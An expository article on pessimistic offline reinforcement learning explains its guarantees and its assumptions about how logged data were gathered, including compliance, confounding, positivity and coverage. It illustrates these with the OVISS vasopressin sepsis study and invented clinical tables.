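# What pessimistic offline learning assumes about how its data were gathered

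## Learning a policy from logged decisions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program learns a rule for choosing actions from the rewards that follow them, usually by trial and error and often over millions of trials in a simulator. In offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, the program learns only from a fixed record of decisions that other people or systems made and what followed. The main reason for working this way is that some decisions affect people. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) mentions clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems. Accurate simulators of patients or students are hard to build, and an algorithm that experiments freely on real people makes its worst choices early, whereas logging a hospital's normal operation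 changes nobody's treatment.

The danger returns when someone uses the learned policy, because it may recommend actions that rarely appear in the data. Pessimistic methods address this by lowering the estimated value of such actions. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) sets a standard that a hospital would presumably want: a policy learned from its records should not be used until someone can certify, with quantified confidence, that it improves on the status quo.

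### A clinical log

Septic shock is a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Clinicians first treat it with norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, and may later add vasopressin, but the best time to add it is unsettled. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to derive a rule for when to start vasopressin from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals.

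They divided each stay into hours. The *state* s describes the patient in a given hour through 14 changing measurements, such as vital signs, laboratory values and organ support, and fixed facts such as age. The *action* a is to start vasopressin or not to start it. The *reward* r is a number that combines death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, serum lactate, organ failure score and norepinephrine dose. In *ABC’S of AI*, a clinicians' guide to appraising such studies, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) give two of the weights as −20 for a death and +1 for a lower norepinephrine dose. They point out that the small rewards can recur hour after hour and may outweigh the penalty for dying. The choice of reward therefore reflects a judgement about what matters, and no later step in the learning corrects it.

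A *policy* π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *logging policy*, written π_D here, is whatever chose the actions in the data; in OVISS it is a mixture of the habits of many clinicians. The *value* of a policy is the total reward it earns on average:

J(π) = E_π[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. OVISS set it at 0.99 per hour, so a reward a day later counts for about 79 percent of an immediate one. Most algorithms work with Q(s,a), the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. This set-up relies on the Markov assumption that the recorded state and the action contain everything that matters for what comes next, so two patients with the same 14 measurements count as the same case even if one is recovering and the other is deteriorating.

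The learned rule differed greatly from clinical practice. In three other datasets covering 10,217 patients, it would have started vasopressin in 87 percent of patients, while clinicians did so in 31 percent. It would also have started the drug at a lower median norepinephrine dose, 0.20 instead of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Even among the 2,362 patients for whom both the rule and the clinicians chose vasopressin, the starting hour matched in only 14 percent of cases. The records provide direct evidence about the rule only from hours in which a clinician happened to act as the rule would have. Such evidence is limited to the log's *support*, the set of state-action pairs that the data-gathering process produces with more than zero probability.

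### Why rarely tried actions look good

Jiang and Xie use a problem with only one state, where a policy is just a choice among actions, to explain the basic difficulty. In an invented example, a log covers eleven treatments, and outcomes vary from patient to patient with a standard deviation of 1. One treatment has 10,000 records and a true average benefit of 0.3. The other ten have four records each and a true average benefit of zero. The typical error of an average is 0.01 over 10,000 records and 0.5 over four. If the errors follow a normal curve, a learner that picks the highest observed average will choose one of the ten treatments with no average benefit about 96 percent of the time.

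Each of the eleven averages is unbiased, but picking the largest can still select a useless treatment. There are ten groups of only four patients, and just one of them has to do well enough by chance for this to happen.

Pessimism replaces each estimate with a lower one, R̂(a) − b(a), where R̂(a) is the observed average and b(a) is the uncertainty penalty. Let b be two typical errors: 0.02 for the treatment with many records and 1 for the others. The good treatment now scores about 0.28, and a useless one has to show an average above 1.28 to beat it. At least one of the ten manages that about 5 percent of the time. There is also a general bound. Write R(a) for the true average, a* for the best action and â for the action with the highest lower estimate. As long as every lower estimate does lie below the truth,

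R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − [R̂(a*) − b(a*)]

The loss from choosing â is at most the amount by which the learner underestimates the value of the best action. This bound does not depend on how little the learner knows about the other ten actions. The theorem for pessimistic value iteration rests on the same argument, extended to sequences of decisions.

Sequences also make the original problem worse. To estimate Q(s,a), a standard algorithm adds the observed reward to the highest estimated Q in the next state. Each estimate therefore depends on other estimates, and taking the maximum at every step favors overrated actions. The error then passes back to the earlier actions that lead there. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named this extrapolation error and measured it on a simulated hopping robot. In one experiment, two copies of the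 same algorithm trained side by side on identical data, but only one of them chose the actions that generated it. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, all the data came from a trained expert, and the learner soon moved to actions the expert would not have taken, while its value estimates grew without limit. An algorithm that can act would try the overrated action, observe the poor result and revise the estimate, but an offline algorithm cannot make that correction.

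### Three families of remedy

One family of methods lowers the value estimates themselves. The best-known example is conservative Q-learning, or CQL, from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. While it fits Q to the log, CQL also pushes down the values of actions that the current policy favours and pushes up the values of actions that the log contains. In the simplest case, each update subtracts

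b(s,a) = α [ π(a|s) / π_D(a|s) − 1 ]

from the estimate, where α sets the strength. The subtraction is large when the policy often wants an action that the logging policy seldom took. Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough α the policy's estimated value falls below its true value with high probability, and that the α this requires shrinks as records accumulate. Medical researchers already use the method: *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* applied CQL to the records of 3,070 patients and reported higher expected returns than clinicians achieved, though both the policy and the comparison come from retrospective records.

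Other methods restrict the policy to actions that resemble those in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a generative model on the log to propose actions like those recorded in similar states; the learner takes the proposal with the highest estimated value, after a small adjustment. They proved that, in finite problems where each action has a fixed result, a simple version of this algorithm does at least as well as the logging policy from any state in the log. TD3+BC, a variant that needs less computation, adds a term to the training objective that rewards imitating the logged actions; *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) describes this as implicit pessimism. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects to all these methods because strict constraints can rule out the best policy and the logging policy may be hard to obtain in real applications.

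Model-based methods first learn a simulator from the log, then train a policy inside it on a reduced reward, r(s,a) − b(s,a), where b is a multiple of the simulator's estimated error at (s,a). According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the estimate typically comes from training several models and measuring how much their predictions disagree. *MOPO* (2020), which introduced one such method, proves that the resulting policy performs about as well as any policy that keeps to well-modelled states, provided the error estimate is sound. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applied the approach to physical robots. Medicine is a harder case. *Medical world models* (2026) cautions that physicians' behaviour and their selection of patients for treatment confound clinical records, and that a wrong simulator can amplify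 the bias. Disagreement between models is a poor way to detect such errors, because models trained on the same skewed records may agree closely and all be wrong.

### What happened and what would happen

A log shows what happened to the patients who received a drug. Learning a policy requires estimating what would happen if the drug went to the patients the policy selects, and their outcomes can be very different. Another invented log covers 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill. The drug cuts the risk of death by ten percentage points for everyone, from 60 to 50 percent in severely ill patients and from 20 to 10 percent in mildly ill ones. Clinicians give it to most of the severely ill patients and few of the mildly ill ones.

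| | Received the drug | Did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 patients, 200 deaths | 100 patients, 60 deaths |
| Mild | 50 patients, 5 deaths | 450 patients, 90 deaths |
| All | 450 patients, 46% died | 550 patients, 27% died |

If the data don't record severity, the learner has only the bottom row to work from, and there a helpful drug looks lethal. Learned sepsis policies have in fact withheld treatment from the sickest patients.

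Causal inference, the part of statistics that studies the effects of interventions, has a vocabulary for this. The *potential outcomes* of a patient are the result that would follow under each available action, R(1) with the drug and R(0) without it; the log can contain only one of the two. Ge, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Causal Decision Making*, give the formula that leads from the log to the missing quantity. Take the average outcome of an action within each group z of similar patients, then weight the groups by their share of the whole population:

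E[R(a)] = Σ_z P(z) · E[R | a, z]

When severity is recorded, we can calculate that the risk of death would be 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 30 percent if everyone received the drug and 40 percent if nobody did.

The calculation requires two conditions. *Positivity* means that every action of interest had a non-zero chance of being taken in every relevant situation. If clinicians had given the drug to every severe case, the table's cell for untreated severe cases would be empty, and the formula would have no outcomes to average there. *Exchangeability* means that, given the recorded state, the choice of action carries no further information about what its outcome would be. In the example, this holds if the log includes severity. Otherwise, severity is a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded factor that influenced both the action and the outcome.

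*Selection bias* is a separate problem that arises when the events in a record affect whether it is included in the data. The OVISS records stop at recovery, discharge from intensive care or 120 hours, whichever came first, so the later hours cover only patients who had neither recovered nor been discharged.

OVISS shows how hard it is to be sure of exchangeability in practice. Clinicians started vasopressin at a median organ failure score of 9, while the typical score at the onset of shock was about 5, so the treated patients were sicker than average. The model adjusted for that score but had no data on the source of the infection or on when doctors brought that source under control, and Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that it did not fully capture clinicians' subjective judgement. Patients whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of dying (an odds ratio of 0.81), but a hidden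 factor that raised the likelihood of both following the rule and dying by about 46 percent could account for the whole difference. Murray and colleagues add that randomised trials of vasopressin and related drugs give only low-certainty evidence of fewer deaths, with a relative risk of 0.95 and an interval that includes no effect. Although the two figures are on different scales, the benefit in OVISS is larger than the trials suggest, and confounding is one possible reason.

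### Three meanings of "safe"

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that the single label "safe RL" hides important distinctions, and that each study should state which failure it controls, over what period, and who has the authority to intervene. The label covers at least three claims, and the invented log shows how they differ.

"Safe" can mean *close to the data*, meaning that the log contains ample precedent for whatever the policy recommends. The policy "never give the drug" passes easily, with 550 precedents across severe and mild cases. The methods described above control this property most directly. Pure imitation stays closest to the data, but *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) observes that imitating clinicians reproduces their practice without improving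 on it.

"Safe" can also mean "no worse than current practice", which is roughly what Steier's certificate would establish. Of the 1,000 patients, 355 died under the clinicians' decisions, and about 400 would die if the drug were never given. A policy can therefore stay well inside the support and still lead to about 45 more deaths than current practice.

The most demanding sense is *free of harm*. Giving the drug to everyone would reduce deaths to about 300, but it could still kill a few patients who react badly to it. Matching current practice does not meet this standard either if current practice is harmful. Zhao argues that designers should not express absolute clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because an optimiser can trade them off against gains elsewhere. Zhao also argues that limits on average harm may be too weak where a rare violation is severe.

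Pessimism does not help a learner that has no record of severity. With 1,000 patients, a penalty of two standard errors is about 5 percentage points for the drug and 4 for withholding it, far too small to overturn a 19-point gap that wrongly favors withholding. With a million patients treated in the same way, both penalties fall below 0.2 points, and the learner would still wrongly recommend withholding the drug, now with near certainty. The penalty measures how much data there is, but safety also depends on who chose the actions, what they knew, and which cases were logged. A small penalty therefore implies a small error only under certain assumptions about how the data were gathered.

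## What the pessimistic guarantee says and what it requires

In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) proved how much a penalty can protect a learner making a sequence of decisions. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last decision to the first and subtracts the penalty b(s,a) at every step. Online learners often add a term of the same form as a bonus, to encourage actions they have seldom tried.

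They assume that every episode lasts H steps, that each reward lies between 0 and 1, and that later rewards count in full. The central quantity is the *Bellman backup*. If V gives the value of each state at the next step, the backup is the expected value of taking action a now:

(BV)(s,a) = E[ r + V(s′) | s, a ]

Here s′ is the next state. The learner has to estimate this expectation from the log. A hat marks an estimate, so B̂V̂ is the estimated backup of an estimated value.

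### Working backwards

The algorithm starts at step H, after which there is nothing more to earn, and repeats five operations:

1. Estimate the backup B̂V̂ for every state and action, using the logged rewards and next states and the values V̂ already computed for the following step.
2. Subtract b(s,a).
3. Truncate the result: raise anything negative to zero, and lower anything above the number of remaining steps to that number, since no policy can earn more.
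4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, Q̂(s,a), and store that result as V̂(s).
5. Move back one step.

In an invented log, clinicians treated 925 patients in shock for two hours each. Each hour earns a reward of up to 1 for adequate blood pressure. For illustration, let b be the number of hours left divided by the square root of the number of records.

| Hour and state | Action | Records | Estimated backup | b | Lower estimate |
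|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, stable | Wait | 400 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 2, stable | Drug | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2, unstable | Wait | 121 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 2, unstable | Drug | 400 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 1, in shock | Wait | 25 | 1.29 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 1, in shock | Drug | 900 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 1.11 |

In hour two, the algorithm waits if the patient is stable and gives the drug otherwise, so the two states are worth 0.85 and 0.55. It then uses those values to compare the actions in hour one. Of the 25 patients for whom clinicians waited, 20 became stable, and the average reward in the first hour was 0.5, so the estimated value of waiting is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 1.29. The estimate for the drug is lower, at 1.18, but it is based on 900 records instead of 25. The algorithm therefore subtracts a smaller penalty from it and chooses the drug. Without any penalty, the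 algorithm would wait in hour one and then give the drug to stable patients in hour two, a choice based on data from only four patients.

### Where the loss comes from

Jin and colleagues measure a policy's *suboptimality*, the difference between the value of the best policy π* and the value of the learned policy π̂. To trace its sources they define an evaluation error at each step, the true backup minus the number that the algorithm actually uses:

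ι(s,a) = (BV̂)(s,a) − Q̂(s,a)

A negative ι means that the algorithm has overrated the action. The suboptimality is then exactly the sum of three terms, each added up over the H steps:

| Term | Name |
|---|---|
| −E_π̂[ ι ] | Spurious correlation |
| +E_π*[ ι ] | Intrinsic uncertainty |
| +E_π*[ Q̂(s,π*) − Q̂(s,π̂) ] | Optimisation error |

Spurious correlation sums the errors along the learned policy's path, while intrinsic uncertainty sums them along the best policy's path. Optimisation error is the difference between the two policies' choices, measured by the algorithm's own estimates. It is never positive if the algorithm always picks the action with the highest estimate.

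Jin and colleagues illustrate the split with a single state and several actions, and it can also be calculated for the eleven treatments. The luckiest of the ten useless treatments will typically show an average benefit of about 0.77 in the data, while the good one will show a benefit close to its true 0.3. A learner without a penalty picks that useless treatment. Its loss is the sum of 0.77 from spurious correlation, about zero from intrinsic uncertainty and −0.47 from optimisation error, so the patients lose 0.30 in average benefit.

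The term "spurious correlation" can mislead readers who come from causal inference. Here it means a correlation between the learner's choice and its own sampling errors. It does not involve hidden confounders, and it shrinks as the data include more records of every action.

Relying on plain averages can fail even when almost all the decisions in the log are good. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, consider an action that always gives a reward of 1/2, alongside others that give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of the poor actions appears once in the log and happens to give 1, its average is twice that of the best action. They prove that for any log size of 500 records or more, there is a problem in which the best action fills over 90 percent of the log and a learner that picks the action with the highest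 average still has an expected loss of almost 0.3. With a penalty, the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of records.

### Why subtracting b works

The penalty has to meet one condition. Jin and colleagues call b an *uncertainty quantifier* if, with probability at least 1 − ξ,

| (B̂V̂)(s,a) − (BV̂)(s,a) | ≤ b(s,a)

for every state, every action and every step at once. In words, b must be at least as large as the real estimation error everywhere, including at state-action pairs that the log never contains. The analyst chooses ξ, the tolerated chance of failure.

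The rest takes a few lines. Since Q̂ = B̂V̂ − b,

ι = BV̂ − Q̂ = b − (B̂V̂ − BV̂)

The term in brackets lies between −b and b, so ι lies between 0 and 2b. (Truncation does not disturb this, because the true backup lies within the same limits.) An ι that is never negative means that the algorithm never overrates an action, and it makes the spurious-correlation term zero or less *whichever policy the algorithm ends up choosing*. The optimisation error is also zero or less. Only intrinsic uncertainty remains, and it is at most 2b at each step. This gives the theorem: with probability at least 1 − ξ,

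V^π*(s₁) − V^π̂(s₁) ≤ 2 Σ_h E_π*[ b(s_h, a_h) ]

The loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path from the starting state s₁. In the two-hour example, if the penalties are valid and the best plan is to give the drug at once and afterwards only if the patient is unstable, the loss is at most 2 × (0.07 + 0.05), or about 0.23 out of a possible 2. If the best plan instead begins by waiting, the bound rises to 0.90, because clinicians seldom waited. Someone who has only the log doesn't know which plan is best, so they can't be sure which bound applies.

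The bound does not include penalties off the best policy's path. The theorem also does not require the learned policy to resemble the logging policy. An action that clinicians took 1 percent of the time has 10,000 records in a log of a million, and the algorithm will recommend it if those records show good outcomes. An action is "near the data" if it is well documented, even if clinicians rarely chose it. Jin and colleagues point out that the learned policy can therefore outperform the people who produced the log, whose most frequent actions may be poor ones.

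They also show that intrinsic uncertainty is unavoidable. In their hard case, the first action determines the probability of moving to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step rather than one that gives no reward. The process then stays in that state. To choose well, an algorithm must tell two opening actions apart, and no algorithm can compensate for having few records of them in the log. Across all such problems, no algorithm can improve on the bound by more than a scaling factor.

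### Finding a penalty that is large enough

A useless penalty can easily satisfy the definition of an uncertainty quantifier. If b equals the largest value that any policy could earn, it exceeds the error, but every estimate falls to zero and the algorithm has no basis for choosing. Finding a penalty that is both valid and small takes work.

Jin and colleagues do this for linear problems, in which d known features of the state and action determine the expected reward and the chances of each next state. When each state-action pair has a feature of its own, their penalty is

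b(s,a) = β / √(n + 1)

where n is the number of times the pair occurs in the log at that step. The general formula works in the same way, but counts how often the log has explored each *direction* among the features, so that similar patients can lend each other evidence. The multiplier is β = c · d · H · √log(2dHK/ξ), with K the number of episodes and c a constant that the proof leaves unspecified.

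OVISS, the vasopressin study, has 3,608 patients followed for up to 120 hours. For a log of that size, with 15 features scaled to length one and a 5 percent chance that the guarantee fails, the penalty would be about 130 if c were 1, even for a combination of features that occurred in every patient's record at that hour. A patient's total reward is at most 120, so all the estimates would be zero. Jin and colleagues tighten the multiplier in a variant that uses separate parts of the data for each step, and Steier reports that Li and colleagues have since settled how many records are necessary in problems small enough to tabulate. Still, anyone who wants a useful policy from a few thousand patients will probably have to use a smaller b than the linear proof supports, and the theorem does not cover that policy.

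Neural networks widen the gap because, as Jiang and Xie explain, valid error bars at each state and action are hard to obtain outside the linear case. A common shortcut is to train a network and apply the linear formula to its last-layer features as though they had been known from the start, but the guarantee then no longer holds. Jiang and Xie also describe an alternative that needs no b at each point. It keeps every value function that fits the log acceptably well and judges each policy by the least favourable of them. This method has attractive statistical properties, but it requires a nested optimisation that is difficult to run with neural networks. Practical versions have so far replaced that optimisation with updates that the theory does not cover.

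Steier describes similar open problems. Most results assume that the chosen class of functions contains the true values exactly, and many add stronger conditions that can rarely be checked in practice. When the class is wrong, the error combines the misfit of the functions with sampling noise and poor coverage, and theorists cannot yet describe precisely how these trade off. A penalty computed from record counts reflects only part of this error.

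### Compliance

So far the argument has taken for granted that B̂V̂ estimates the right thing. Jin and colleagues state this as an assumption, which they call *compliance*. Given the recorded state and action, logged rewards and next states must follow the law of the decision problem that the policy will face, whatever happened in earlier episodes:

P_log( r, s′ | s, a, earlier episodes ) = P( r, s′ | s, a )

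The proof uses compliance to show that a particular formula for b exceeds the error. Jin and colleagues call the assumption "minimal" and label their guarantee "Assumption-Free", in quotation marks. This is fair compared with earlier theory, since most earlier theorems also required the log to cover every state and action reasonably well. By the standards of causal inference, however, compliance is a demanding assumption with several parts.

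One part is the absence of hidden confounders. The left-hand side of the equation describes what happened when somebody chose the action, and the right-hand side describes what happens when the new policy sets it, which causal inference writes as do(a). *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (2020) points out that a hidden confounder makes P(s′ | s, a) differ from P(s′ | s, do(a)). *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) gives the example of human drivers, who have a wider field of vision than the camera on which a robot driver relies. A driver may brake for a child whom the camera misses. Braking is then associated with danger in the log, but the camera data don't show why.

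Compliance also rules out recording that depends on outcomes. The left-hand side describes only the cases that reached the log, so if a hospital loses the files of patients who died soon after a treatment, the logged results for that treatment come only from the survivors.

The environment must also stay the same. Suppose a hospital learns a policy from last year's patients and then starts giving norepinephrine earlier. Patients with the same 14 measurements may now respond differently to vasopressin than the log shows, even though the log was accurate when it was recorded.

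Finally, the recorded state has to be sufficient, which is the Markov assumption again. This can fail even in a randomised trial. If the state omits how much of a drug a patient has already received, the results logged for each state reflect the mix of past doses given in the trial. A new policy would lead to a different mix, and the same recorded state would then lead to different results.

Compliance depends little on the motives or skill of the people who acted. Jin and colleagues allow them to choose actions arbitrarily, adapt to earlier episodes, and even act as adversaries. If a clinician read only the 14 recorded measurements and deliberately picked the worst treatment for each patient, the log would still satisfy the assumption, because it would accurately record what those treatments do to such patients. A conscientious clinician who also notices a patient's skin colour and breathing,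 and treats accordingly, can violate it. Good clinicians tend to act on signs like these that the log leaves out, which breaks the exchangeability that the theorem requires.

Later work often builds compliance into the description of the data instead of listing it as an assumption. Rashidinejad and colleagues, like Jiang and Xie, have the true process generate each logged reward and next state. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces this practice to the origins of the standard model, which describes a learner that can intervene in its environment, so that confounding is "generally assumed away a priori". Steier's general formula for how much data a learner needs multiplies factors for coverage and problem complexity, and adjusts for the horizon and the required accuracy and confidence, but it likewise has no factor for a difference between the logged process and the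 real one.

### The right answer to the wrong problem

A confounded log can look sound. Without its severity column, the invented log of 1,000 patients fits a coherent decision problem in which 46 percent of patients die with the drug and 27 percent without it. The log complies with this problem, so the theorem holds. Given enough records, pessimistic value iteration solves that problem almost perfectly and withholds the drug. But in the problem the policy will actually face, 40 percent of patients die without the drug and 30 percent with it.

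The same point follows from the definition of b. Write B_log for the backup that an infinitely long log would reveal. By the triangle inequality, the error that b has to exceed can be as large as

| B̂V̂ − B_log V̂ | + | B_log V̂ − BV̂ |

The left-hand part is sampling error, which shrinks as records accumulate, and the right-hand part is bias, which stays constant. In the example, the bias is 16 percentage points for the drug and 13 for withholding it, so a penalty that keeps shrinking with more records will eventually become invalid.

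Even a valid penalty would not correct the choice here. If b were 16 points for the drug and 13 for withholding it, the lower estimates of survival would be about 39 percent and 60 percent, and the learner would still withhold the drug. The theorem would hold again, but it would guarantee only that the loss is below roughly 31 points, while the actual loss is 10.

Checking the policy on held-out records does not help either, because those records come from the same distribution as the rest of the log. An analyst can, however, test for a hidden factor that persists from hour to hour, as severity does, because a patient's history will then predict outcomes that the current state does not. If a new hidden factor, such as a passing impression at the bedside, arises at each step and then disappears, the log can satisfy the Markov assumption exactly and contain no trace of the problem.

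Pessimism can be extended to confounded logs, but this requires other assumptions. *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (2022) does so with "bridge functions", which use recorded variables as stand-ins for the hidden ones, and applies the penalty to the error in estimating those functions. Jiang and Xie also regard confounding as a significant challenge that calls for tools from causal inference.

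### Coverage of one policy

Suppose now that the log does comply. How much of the problem does it have to cover? Rashidinejad and colleagues answer with a ratio. Let d^π(s,a) be the share of its time that policy π spends at a state-action pair, with later steps counting for less, and let μ(s,a) be that pair's share of the log. The *concentrability* of π is the largest value of the ratio between them:

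C^π = max over (s,a) of d^π(s,a) / μ(s,a)

A C^π of 1 means that the log matches the policy's own behaviour exactly. A value of 100 means that some situation is a hundred times rarer in the log than it would be when the policy is in use. If the policy would do something that the log cannot contain, C^π is infinite.

*All-policy coverage* requires this ratio to be modest for every policy under consideration. Methods that use plain estimates need it because any poorly documented policy might look good by chance. *Single-policy coverage* requires a modest ratio only for the one policy the learner is compared with. In the example with eleven treatments, the good one fills 10,000 of the 10,040 records, so its concentrability is 1.004. For each of the others it is 2,510. If rewards lay between 0 and 1, the bound of Rashidinejad and colleagues would limit the loss against the good treatment to about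 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. With 2,510, the same formula gives 2.6, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

The difference is much larger when decisions come in sequences. Jiang and Xie consider a problem shaped like a branching tree, where every series of choices leads somewhere different. With two actions and 20 steps there are about a million paths, and any log will leave at least one policy with a concentrability of a million or more. All-policy coverage is then infeasible, whereas single-policy coverage needs good records along only one path.

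Jiang and Xie show that the same proof works for *any* comparison policy that the log covers, not only the best one. The learned policy falls short of the comparison policy by at most twice the penalties on the comparison policy's path. If the best treatment is missing from the log, the learner can still compete with the second best. Steier stresses that the logging policy determines an offline learner's coverage, which the learner cannot improve, and that when the concentrability of the target policy is infinite, no amount of data of the same kind will reliably lead to improvement without further assumptions.

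Imitation can do better than pessimism even on a well-covered log. For a single state, Rashidinejad and colleagues compare pessimism with pure imitation, which picks the most common action in the log. If the best action makes up more than half of the log, imitation's expected loss falls exponentially with the number of records, N, much faster than the 1/√N rate they prove for pessimism. If it makes up less than half, imitation can fail completely, while pessimism continues to improve as N grows. They also prove that no single setting of the penalty is optimal in both cases. The better method therefore depends on how well the people in the log chose their actions, which may be unknown.

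### A comparison, not a limit on harm

The theorem measures a policy's loss only relative to another policy. Suppose a log contains two doses of a drug, one that kills 30 percent of patients and one that kills 35 percent, while a third dose that would kill 5 percent never appears. With enough records, pessimism chooses the dose that kills 30 percent. Its loss against the best covered policy is zero, which is complete success by the theorem's standard. Its loss against the untried dose is 25 percentage points. The theorem's bound still holds for that comparison, but b is large for an action without records, so the bound is too loose to show how large the loss is.

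Because the algorithm never overestimates an action's value, its estimate V̂(s₁) is a lower bound on the true value of the policy it learns, as Jiang and Xie show in their version of the proof. In the two-hour example, the policy's average reward would be at least 1.11 out of 2, provided that the penalties are valid and the log complies. This absolute figure is more useful to a hospital than a comparison with an unknown optimum. But it bounds only the average, and an average of 1.11 can come from moderate blood pressure in all patients or from excellent results in most and deaths in the rest. A limit on deaths would need a separate quantity with its own penalty, because the reward combines deaths with all other outcomes.

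Which policy counts as cautious also depends on the designer's objective. Jiang and Xie give an example in which maximising the worst-case value and minimising the worst-case distance from the optimum lead to different policies. A third option is to maximise the worst-case improvement over a fixed reference policy. Jiang and Xie report a result by Bhardwaj and colleagues that the learned policy is then never worse than the reference, as long as the true process is among those that the data leave plausible. If the reference is the logging policy, the data cover it automatically. The resulting guarantee is the closest the theory comes to the certificate of improvement on current practice that Steier asks for.

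## Positivity and overlap, and how to check them

Data gathered under a logging policy cover that policy's own behaviour, but evaluating a different policy requires records of patients who were treated as the new policy would treat them. Analysts can look for such records, and *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* (2026) points out that positivity is the only standard assumption of causal inference that can be checked directly against the data. Researchers in intensive care seldom check it. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* reviewed 79 studies and found that 54 never mentioned positivity and only 20 reported a check. Studies that used reinforcement learning tended to omit their causal assumptions more often than studies that used g-methods, the usual epidemiological tools for treatments that change over time.

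### One decision and a whole course of treatment

Take a choice between giving a treatment and withholding it, and write e(s) for the probability that a patient in state s receives it. Statisticians call e(s) the *propensity score*. Positivity requires

0 < e(s) < 1

in every state that can occur. *Strict overlap*, as D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) define it in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, requires a fixed floor η, somewhere between 0 and 0.5, such that

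η ≤ e(s) ≤ 1 − η

A treatment satisfies positivity even if only one patient in a million receives it. But the smallest variance that a general-purpose estimate of the average effect can achieve contains the terms 1/e(s) and 1/(1 − e(s)), which can grow without limit unless e(s) is bounded away from 0 and 1. Without those bounds, the usual guarantee that error shrinks like 1/√n with n records fails unless the analyst makes assumptions about how outcomes depend on the state.

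Both conditions concern how actions are chosen once a patient is in a given state. Concentrability also depends on how often a policy brings patients into that state, and therefore on every earlier decision. If the log for the 20-step branching tree comes from tossing a fair coin at every step, each action has a probability of 0.5 everywhere, which is the best possible overlap. A policy that always follows one path still has a concentrability of about a million. If every action has a probability of at least η, the ratio is at most 1/η after one decision and 1/η^H after H decisions. With η = 0.1 and 13 decisions, that limit is ten trillion.

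Conversely, if clinicians never use one of the actions, positivity fails, but a policy that also never uses it may still have a concentrability near 1. *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* gives the matching condition for a single policy: any action the policy might take after a given history must have had some chance of being taken by the people in the log after the same history. Ring and Schomaker (2025) give a simple example in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, in which a rule that gives women 5 grams of a drug and men 3 grams requires only records of women who took 5 grams and men who took 3.

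### Never given, or missing from the sample

An action may be absent from the log because nobody would ever take it in that situation, which epidemiologists call a structural, or deterministic, violation of positivity. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a 2025 primer for stroke researchers, gives two examples. Under current guidelines, patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke do not receive clot-dissolving drugs, and patients without a blocked large vessel do not have a clot mechanically removed. A violation can also occur by chance, when the treatment was possible but no patient of that kind in the sample received it.

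When a log contains no examples of an action, a count-based penalty is the same whether the action is rare or ruled out. Suppose a log holds 100 patients of some kind, and clinicians give such patients a certain drug 1 percent of the time. There is a 37 percent chance that none of the 100 received it. If none did, the penalty of Jin and colleagues, β/√(n + 1), where n is the number of patients who received the drug, equals β, just as it would if a guideline ruled the drug out. With 1,000 patients, about ten will have received the drug, and the penalty falls to roughly 0.3β. Under the guideline, it stays at β however many patients are recorded.

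Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, observes that logging policies often implement hard eligibility rules or safety constraints. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, expect system designers to give zero probability to actions with poor rewards, to protect users while the data accumulate. An action may therefore be missing from the data in some states because somebody judged it dangerous. A penalty large enough to satisfy the theorem keeps the policy away from the action either way. With the smaller penalties used in practice, a forbidden action can still rank highest in states where every recorded action turned out badly. If the designers know of such a rule, they should remove the action from the available choices where the rule applies.

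Ring and Schomaker doubt that truly structural violations are common. They argue that even where a drug is contraindicated, some clinician or patient will occasionally ignore the advice, so the probability of treatment is very low but not zero, and within a single dataset both kinds of violation amount to sparse data. This is a reasonable point about estimation, but the few patients who receive a contraindicated drug are likely to be exceptions for some reason, and their outcomes may be weak evidence of what the drug would do to the rest.

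### What extra measurements cost

Recording more of what clinicians notice is the obvious remedy for hidden confounders, but it also reduces overlap, as D'Amour and colleagues show. The more of a clinician's reasons the state contains, the better it predicts the clinician's choice. In the extreme case, the record fully determines the treatment, so exchangeability holds but positivity fails completely. An older computer system that applied a fixed rule to the recorded state would have produced this kind of log.

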